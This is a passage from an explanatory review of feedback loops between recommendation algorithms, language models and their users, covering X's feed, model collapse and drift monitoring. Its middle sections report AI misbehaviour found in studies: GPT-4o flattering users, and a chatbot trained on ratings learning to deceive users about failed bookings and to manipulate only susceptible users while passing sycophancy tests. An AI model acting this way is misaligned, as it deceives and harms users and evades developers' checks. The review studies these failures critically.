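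In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for a feedback loop that could explain this gap. They asked 715 US users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and recorded which of those posts the algorithm promoted. The researchers then used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post.

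They compared the rankings of values with a correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch with the algorithm was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the correlation was again about −0.20 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

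Replies might explain the mismatch. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to like and repost content that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions in the study, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would make up about two thirds of the total weight. A Democrat who argues with a conservative post could therefore cause the algorithm to show them more such posts, and replying to those could reinforce the effect.

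This would be a feedback loop in which people's behaviour misrepresents what they want, even though their preferences stay the same. But the study did not test this loop experimentally. It recorded people's reactions only during the 24 hours after it collected their feeds, so it can't show that earlier replies caused the mismatch. It also covered only 961 reactions from 149 people, and the evidence about replies comes from roughly 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data.

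News coverage went further than the evidence. Engadget called the promoted posts "ragebait" in its headline, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026), but the study measured the values in posts, not how angry they made readers. The values that X promoted most included obedience to rules, security and tradition.

### How feeds change what people post

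All these experiments compare people who see different selections from the same supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that algorithms also change the supply. When a feed rewards some messages with attention, users who post learn what spreads and produce more of it. This changes the posts available to everyone, including people who have turned the algorithm off.

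An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds would miss this effect. Suppose 20 percent of posts would be angry if no platform ranked by engagement, but ranking encourages people to write more of them and the share rises to 30 percent. The algorithm also favors angry posts, so they make up 45 percent of the algorithmic feed. An experiment would compare this with the 30 percent in the chronological feed and estimate the algorithm's effect at 15 percentage points. The full effect is 25 points, because ranking also raised the share in the chronological feed from 20 to 30 percent.

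Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how much the supply has changed. The idea is plausible given an earlier finding by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for posts expressing moral outrage were more likely to express outrage later. But that study concerned social approval in general, which can encourage outrage even on a platform without a ranking algorithm. Measuring the algorithm's contribution would require comparing whole communities that use different rankings, since people in the same community read each other's posts.

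### What weeks-long experiments cannot detect

Short experiments can easily miss slow changes. In the X experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of turning the algorithm on ran from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. If another algorithm changed people's views by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the total change after seven weeks would be less than 0.02, far too small for a study of that size to distinguish from zero. After five years at the same rate, the total would be 0.6. Nobody knows whether such effects would continue to grow, level off or fade as people got used to the feed.

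An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed moved 1 percent of its users by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be only 0.01 standard deviations. Figures for average exposure have the same weakness. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* points out that content from Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election but made up only about 0.004 percent of what Americans saw in their feeds. The percentage puts the large total in perspective, but it doesn't show whether the content was spread evenly or concentrated among a small group of users.

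These experiments also cannot measure what happens when a platform retrains its model on the behaviour of everyone it has influenced. They do capture how a feed adapts to one participant's clicks and follows, which can happen within days. But the underlying model learns from all of a platform's users at once. The few thousand people in the X experiment supplied a tiny share of its data, so the model would have learned almost exactly the same things without them.

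## How language models and their users shape each other

Unlike a feed, which mostly selects from what other people have posted, a language model writes its own text, so both the content and the wording can influence people. Developers then train later versions on people's ratings, conversations and published writing. Personal agents that act through users' own accounts spread widely in 2026 and give these feedback loops more channels. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can send email and make purchases (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Fortune, December 2026).

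### Training on users' approval

Developers adjust a chatbot by reinforcement learning, using reward signals to score its answers. When users' ratings are one of these signals, they influence each update to the model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the model's primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

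The company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Results from prepared tests looked good before the launch, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the model, and OpenAI launched it on that basis despite the testers' doubts. But the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. If people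 reward flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testing more weight, and let bad behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help with flattery that people tire of, but a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people, as in the earlier example of Alice and her diet.

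The episode is evidence that real users' approval can favour flattery, although OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The episode also covers only part of the loop, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, presumably before ratings of the flattering version could train a successor. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a loop that went unnoticed could repeat every two or three months.

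### Manipulation of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, let such a loop run, but with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round it held short conversations in which another language model played the user and rated the replies. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. They used four settings:

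| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs | Support for the idea | To encourage them |
| Users booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or talk them out of the trip |
| Users unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
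| Users with strong political views | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, all the simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the first setting with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

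Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2 percent of users are susceptible. They approve of 90 percent of encouraging replies and 20 percent of honest ones, and these rates are reversed for everyone else. An honest chatbot then gets approval 88.6 percent of the time, one that encourages everyone gets 21.4 percent, and one that encourages only the susceptible users gets 90 percent. Training will favour the third chatbot, but a developer watching average approval would see a rise of only 1.4 points over the honest one.

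The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and they did not change at all for the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users.

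These results show what training on ratings can produce, but they are little evidence of how often it does. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users gave ratings. They cite one study with real people, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. The stakes in that study were lower, and the evaluators were paid annotators whom the model knew nothing about, whereas a chatbot that knows its user has more information it can use to convince them.

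### Loops within a conversation

People and chatbots can also influence each other without retraining. Each reply depends on the conversation so far, so this can happen within seconds. If someone mentions a suspicion about a colleague and the chatbot agrees, they may state it more firmly, and the chatbot then responds to the firmer version. Stored memory can carry the effect into later conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

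The most carefully controlled evidence on how people absorb a machine's bias comes from much simpler tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, people looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on the answers of 50 people, then showed its judgements to new participants, who always gave their own answer first.

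| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants, before seeing the network's answers | 49.9% |
| New participants, while seeing its answers | 56.3% |
| The same participants, in the last block of trials | 61.4% |

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If nothing in a set of faces helps to predict the label, the most accurate strategy is to give the more common label every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", and it labeled every set "more sad". When they trained it on correct labels with 3 percent switched, its bias stayed at 3 points.

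When people saw other people's judgements instead of the network's, their bias did not grow. Part of the difference came from what they believed about the source. Participants became more biased when they saw human answers labelled as AI or the network's answers labelled as human, but less in both cases than when they knew the answers came from the network.

In another task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm improved their own estimates, and a biased one shifted them by a similar amount in the wrong direction, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot also asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. After seeing these pictures, people became more likely to pick a white man when asked which of six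 people was probably a financial manager.

None of these experiments used a chatbot. The face experiment also stopped after one pass, and the network was never retrained on answers from the people it had influenced. The experiment shows that each half of the loop can strengthen a bias, but not how far the bias would grow over many rounds.

The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic replies are common across leading chatbot models. Such replies can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but people trust and prefer the models that give these replies, and depend on those models more. This would connect the loop within conversations to the slower loop through ratings, since users would reward the replies that mislead them.

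Evidence about delusions is weaker. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* discusses the GPT-4o update in response to a New York Times article about people who began to spiral after asking a chatbot questions. Individual stories can show that this happens, but not how common it is or whether the same people would have become ill without a chatbot. People who are becoming delusional may also talk to chatbots more, so even a strong correlation between heavy use and delusion would not show which came first.

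### The lock-in hypothesis

A feedback loop could also run through a whole population, because millions of people consult the same few models. The models learn people's beliefs from training data and repeat them to other people, whose messages and writing help to train the next version. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

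In one mathematical model, N − 1 users and one language model try to estimate an unknown number. Each user keeps collecting independent but noisy evidence. The language model combines the users' beliefs and reports the result. The users treat this report as new evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the model's. When a belief passes from the users to the model and back, its confidence is multiplied by

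(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Suppose there are 100 users. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, so old beliefs come back a quarter as strong after each round trip. They fade, and fresh evidence leads everyone to the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4. Old beliefs then come back four times as strong after each round trip, while fresh evidence accumulates only at a steady pace, so the errors in the earliest evidence become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that the threshold between these two outcomes is a product of exactly 1.

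With millions of users, this threshold looks easy to pass only if the weight on each user stays the same as the number grows. If the language model instead averages its users' beliefs, giving each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition for lock-in becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the model's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire without human data, could work against lock-in.

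Their simulation replaced the users with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, each starting with an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that was given all their opinions, and then updated their own. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. This adds little to the proof, because the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, the agents received no new evidence, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people do.

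The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations described earlier. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over a year, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of either model. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

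Gradual changes in the world can't easily explain a sudden drop on the date of a version switch. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways, and any of them could affect what people ask about, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had absorbed users' beliefs and fed them back. WildChat also doesn't record what people believe, and someone who asks about fewer moral topics may hold the same opinions as before. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

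### Writing that becomes more alike

Changes in style are easier to measure than changes in belief. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as common in early 2026 as in early 2023. The use of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled, though nearly all of that increase happened by early 2024.

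These counts include pages that chatbots wrote, so they don't show whether people have started to write like chatbots. The average can also change without a loss of variety. If every writer used twice as many dashes as before, their styles would still differ. In an abstract quoted by FlowingData (2026), Dolezal and colleagues report evidence that the spread of AI text makes online writing less varied in meaning and more positive in tone. They found no statistically significant loss of stylistic diversity or factual accuracy.

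### Model collapse and the repeated Gaussian fit

Text on the web also becomes training data. This loop is slower than the others because someone has to publish the text and a developer has to collect it and train a new model. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called model collapse that could occur over many generations of models. The models first lose rare cases and eventually produce something very unlike the original data, often with much less variety.

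The simplest example uses a normal distribution, also called a Gaussian, which a mean and a variance fully describe:

1. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ².
2. Calculate their mean and variance.
3. Draw n new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, discard the old ones, and return to step 2.

Each variance estimate is right on average, but the errors multiply. If one generation halves the variance and the next raises it by half, the variance ends at 75 percent of its starting value. The theorem guarantees that the variance eventually approaches zero, but this takes longer when each generation contains more numbers. With 100 numbers in each generation, the variance typically falls to about 37 percent of the original after 100 generations. With 10,000 numbers, the same loss takes about 10,000 generations.

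The mean drifts too, since each generation adds a new sampling error, and its average squared distance from the true mean grows by σ²/n per generation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected error grows without limit because of this drift, not because of the loss of rare cases that people usually associate with the result.

Rare cases can vanish much sooner. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and each generation consists of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that the next generation won't contain the word, and if it doesn't, a model trained only on those sentences cannot recover it.

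Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model, by fine-tuning each generation on text that the previous one had produced. Later generations predicted real text less accurately and began to produce some sentences that the first model would never have written. But they still learned part of the task, and performance fell only slightly when each generation kept a random 10 percent of the original data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error in an earlier version of this experiment levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model.

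### What happens if developers keep the original data

Developers don't usually delete their old data when they collect more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. The models' test error rose when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the text to all the earlier data, including the original stories. When they accumulated data this way for an image model, its error still rose slowly, and its pictures of faces lost details such as glasses.

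They also proved an upper limit on the error for linear regression. In generation i, the new batch makes up 1/i of all the data, so its sampling error shifts the result by 1/i as much as the first batch's did and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives approximate errors as multiples of the first model's error.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
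|---|---|---|
| Only the newest generated batch | 10 | 100 |
| A larger generated batch each time, without the original data | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| The original data and every generated batch | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The middle row shows that a larger dataset is not enough on its own to prevent model collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that even an experimenter who can't tell real data from generated data can avoid collapse by training on all of it.

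*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. But the two results use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays bounded, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data. In the example above, the accumulated mixture's error stays bounded, but with ten batches it is 1.55 times the first model's, whereas ten batches of real data would reduce it to about a tenth of the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, and two groups of researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from the same chart.

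Later theory has specified more precisely when models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that keeping all the data prevents collapse in models that meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models still collapse severely. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that keeping old data brings no extra benefit if each new sample is larger than the last. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion for when repeated Gaussian fitting can avoid collapse as the share of real data falls towards zero, even if developers treat real and generated data alike.

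Complete failure therefore looks avoidable with ordinary practices. The loss of rare material is a more realistic danger, and Schaeffer and colleagues take it seriously even though they consider the catastrophic predictions overstated. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to estimate this risk from measurements of a single generation, so that developers could assess it before the loss happens.

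### Generated text in real training data

Developers also train models on generated text on purpose, and this can work well if they choose the text carefully. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different data mixtures. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on generated textbooks gave clearly worse results. The study covered only one generation of models, so it can't show what happens when later models are trained on the outputs of these ones.

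*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on generated text, which were competitive with others of similar size. The developers based the text on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, which tied most of it to existing facts, and varied the questions and styles. The models did worse on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect with so few sources.

Developers have less control over what they collect from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. Bestvater and colleagues found 10 percent for July 2026, but they counted the English pages that one detector flagged and didn't correct for the text it misses. Among new English articles, the share has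 stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The share across all pages can keep rising even if the share among new articles doesn't, because new pages gradually outnumber old ones.

Visokay and colleagues also found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected websites, compared with 11.6 percent from the most connected ones. The least connected sites belong to small businesses, local organizations and individuals. If much of the web's rare material is on sites like these, generated text is spreading fastest where it would do the most harm to future models' training data.

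## How drift is detected, and why feedback loops hide it

An organization that runs a model needs to detect drift as it happens, usually with incomplete data. Inputs and predictions are available immediately, but outcomes may take months to arrive, and some never do. Many monitors therefore use only inputs. Others measure accuracy once outcomes arrive, or estimate it without them. The results of all these methods are harder to interpret when the model affects the data.

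### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test calculates how often two sets of data would differ at least as much as they do if both came from the same distribution. For drift detection, one set usually comes from training and the other from a recent period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for numerical inputs, compares the share of cases at or below each value. If 40 percent of a bank's original applicants earned $30,000 or less and 52 percent of this month's applicants do, the gap at that income is 12 percentage points. The test uses the largest gap found at any income.

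With enough data, such a test detects changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank where 50 percent of customers were men when it developed its model, and 50.5 percent are men now. With 100,000 customers in each sample, chance would produce a difference this large only 0.15 percent of the time, so the test would alert the bank.

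Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. The bank divides an input, such as income, into bins. If qⱼ is the share of cases in bin j when the bank developed the model and pⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

For two equal bins that become 70 and 30 percent, this gives

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

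A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. By this rule, 0.17 is a small change. The extra half a percent of men gives a PSI of only 0.0001.

Critics object that the rule does not account for the sample size or the number of bins. Small samples vary by chance, which raises the index even when nothing has changed. With ten bins, a large original sample and no drift, n new cases give an average PSI of roughly 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no drift, using an alarm threshold of 0.2. The PSI gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than 2 days with 200.

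The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size. When Singh added drift by shifting people's recorded ages, the test detected the larger shifts on up to 90 percent of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the inputs jointly, also gave few false alarms but detected almost none of this drift, which affected only one input.

### Harmless changes and silent failures

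Even when an alarm correctly detects that the inputs have changed, it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. For example, if a model is right on 90 percent of cases in each of two equally large groups, and one group then becomes more common, the change can set off the alarm. But overall accuracy remains 90 percent as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

| What changes | PSI | Accuracy afterwards |
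|---|---|---|
| The groups' shares become 70 and 30 percent | 0.17 | 90% |
| Outcomes in one group change, and accuracy there falls to 60 percent | 0 | 75% |

The index can rise when a change is harmless and stay at zero when a change does damage, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists both problems as blind spots of input monitoring. The second problem might affect a bank's debt-collection model during a period of inflation. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that customers may become less able to pay while the attributes in the model stay the same.

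Monitoring predictions has similar limits. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a change in predictions can be seen without labels but doesn't prove that the model has got worse. The average prediction can also hide drift. If a change in one input lowers applicants' predicted risk and a change in another raises it, the two effects may cancel out.

Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) most commonly discussed the problem of alerts that went off while the model was working adequately. Some teams silenced alerts, at the risk of missing a real decline. A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), describes a team whose new members dreaded being on call and first had to shadow colleagues until they knew the usual patterns.

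In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) report similar complaints from focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organizations. One team got a cleaner signal by reacting only when several measures changed together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. But real faults also went unnoticed, including a mistaken filter that excluded a quarter of one company's data for months.

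In an October 2026 paper, Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between input drift and lost performance as weak. They base this on the interviews and focus groups, which recorded engineers' experience but did not calculate a correlation. The claim is plausible, since the table above shows how one of the two can occur without the other, but the table does not show how often this happens.

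### Tracking errors once outcomes arrive

When outcomes are available, engineers can monitor errors directly. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), a standard algorithm from 2004, works as follows:

1. After each labelled case, calculate the model's error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of cases.
2. Store the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
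3. Issue a warning if p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and start to save new cases.
4. Declare drift if p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. Train a new model on the saved cases and start again.

If a model errs on 10 percent of its first 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the threshold for drift is about 12.8 percent. If the error rate on new cases then doubles to 20 percent, the running error rate plus its standard error will typically pass the threshold after about 240 more cases.

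DDM can detect concept shift even when the inputs look the same, but its speed depends on how quickly outcomes arrive. A bank that records defaults over 12 months may have to wait a year for those 240 outcomes. ADWIN, another common detector, keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs from the newer part's by more than chance would explain. Engineers can apply ADWIN to errors, or to an input if outcomes are late.

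### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model makes half of its predictions with 90 percent confidence and half with 60 percent, its expected accuracy is 75 percent. If the less confident predictions later make up 80 percent of the total, expected accuracy falls to 66 percent. The estimate is reliable only if the confidence levels are still right for new cases, and concept shift can make them wrong. *FMMO* (2026) adds that such an estimate can signal a decline but can't explain its cause or identify the groups it affects.

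Other methods rely on old labels. Reweighting, described earlier, assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and gives them the old cases' labels. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not, as when a software fault corrupts the data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that estimating accuracy without labels is impossible unless one assumes something about the shift. Suppose loan applicants in two cities look identical on paper, but a model's predictions are correct for 90 percent of them in one city and 60 percent in the other. A method without outcome data has the same information in both cities, so it must give the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of them. More unlabelled cases would not help because, according to *The Label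 Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), they give a more precise picture of the inputs but can't reveal how outcomes depend on them.

### Counterfactual model testing

The October 2026 paper by Leest and colleagues deals with cases where the population changes and the data pipeline breaks at the same time. Their method, counterfactual model testing, recreates both changes in old data with known outcomes:

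1. Engineers identify faults from records that many pipelines already keep, such as whether a database lookup failed or how old a stored summary is.
2. They introduce the same faults into the old data. If age is now missing for 60 percent of users, they remove it from 60 percent of the old records and fill the gaps as the deployed system would.
3. They reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults have not affected.
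4. They run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, which gives an estimate of its current performance.
5. They repeat the test with one fault repaired. The difference estimates how much that repair would help.

The researchers added faults to real datasets and compared each method's estimate with the model's true accuracy. The table gives the average error in percentage points when the fault was missing data. TableShift is a collection of 12 datasets for studying drift.

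| Method | TableShift | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweighting alone | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Counterfactual testing | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Counterfactual testing was usually the most accurate method, but assuming no change gave a slightly better F1 score on the loan data.

In a 12-week simulation of monitoring the music service, the size of a fault poorly predicted its harm. In week 6, a lookup failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little, and correcting a change in the payment codes would have helped more. In week 12, updating an old summary of users' activity would have lowered the F1 score.

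The method also failed to predict a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of cancellations nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, but their method would miss many kinds of concept shift because it assumes that outcomes still depend in the same way on the inputs used for reweighting. Most of the tests assumed that engineers had already found every fault, and the errors were larger when they had not.

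### How a feedback loop distorts the evidence

All these methods are easiest to interpret when the data change independently of the model. A lender has no outcomes for the applicants it turned away, so DDM can't raise an alarm about the good borrowers among them. When a hospital model's share of correct warnings falls, it may be only because staff acted on the warnings. Rising engagement on a news site may come from better predictions or from changes in the users.

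Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues tested standard drift detectors on a simulated feedback loop in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). Whenever the model classified a case correctly, similar cases became more common. DDM never detected this drift, because the model's error rate fell and DDM responds only to a rise. ADWIN, which monitored the inputs, detected all but the weakest drift when the model was a simple threshold rule, but its alarms would have looked the same if the drift had come from outside the loop. The loop could also stabilize, in which case the distribution stops changing and, as explained earlier, new data give no reason to doubt the model.

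The researchers' own detector, CheckerBoard, works like an experiment. It divides an input's range into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the model would predict. After a set number of cases, such as 1,000, it swaps the predictions between blocks. If cases become more common in the blocks that currently have the right prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because outside drift is unlikely to follow the swaps.

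CheckerBoard gave false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs without feedback. It almost always detected simulated feedback added to real datasets on water quality and loans, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17 percent of cases were fraud. A more serious obstacle is that it must deliberately give some people wrong predictions, which Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge may be unethical or infeasible.

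### Monitoring a readmission model

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) examine how a hospital could monitor a model without giving wrong predictions. Their hypothetical model estimates a patient's risk of returning within 30 days, with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. Clinicians see both estimates and choose one option, so the hospital never learns what would have happened under the other.

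Selective follow-up can make a good model look bad. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return without follow-up, and 60 of them would. Half of the 100 are frail and have an 80 percent risk, while the others have a 40 percent risk. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 90 percent of the frail patients and 10 percent of the others. Of the 50 patients left without follow-up, 5 are frail, of whom 4 return, and 45 are not, of whom 18 return. Only 44 percent of these 50 patients return, although 60 percent of all the flagged patients would have returned without follow-up.

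Inverse propensity weighting can correct the estimate. Frail patients had a 10 percent chance of going without follow-up, so each one who went without it counts ten times. The others had a 90 percent chance, so each of them who went without it counts about 1.11 times. The weighted total is 60 returns among 100 patients, which is correct.

The correction requires positivity, meaning that every type of patient has some chance of each treatment. If clinicians always arranged follow-up for frail patients, there would be no frail patients without follow-up to give extra weight to. It also requires conditional exchangeability, meaning that among patients with the same recorded information, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare. This fails if clinicians judge frailty by eye without recording it. A hospital can satisfy both conditions by assigning follow-up at random with known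 probabilities, which may still be higher for high-risk patients.

Feng and colleagues compare three criteria for raising an alarm. Two use the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients predicted to return who do return, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share predicted not to return who don't return.

| Reason for an alarm | Assumptions with ordinary hospital data | Assumptions with randomized data |
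|---|---|---|
| Average PPV or NPV is too low | Positivity and exchangeability | Positivity |
| PPV or NPV is too low in a chosen subgroup | Positivity and exchangeability | Positivity |
| Predicted risks are too extreme for any type of patient | Exchangeability | None |

The averages are the easiest to interpret, but they can hide a decline in a small group. With ordinary data, the PPV and NPV criteria also require a preliminary period for the hospital to learn how clinicians choose treatments. The criterion for extreme risks doesn't need this period, because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received. It is also the strictest criterion, so an alarm may mean only that the model was never well calibrated for some small group.

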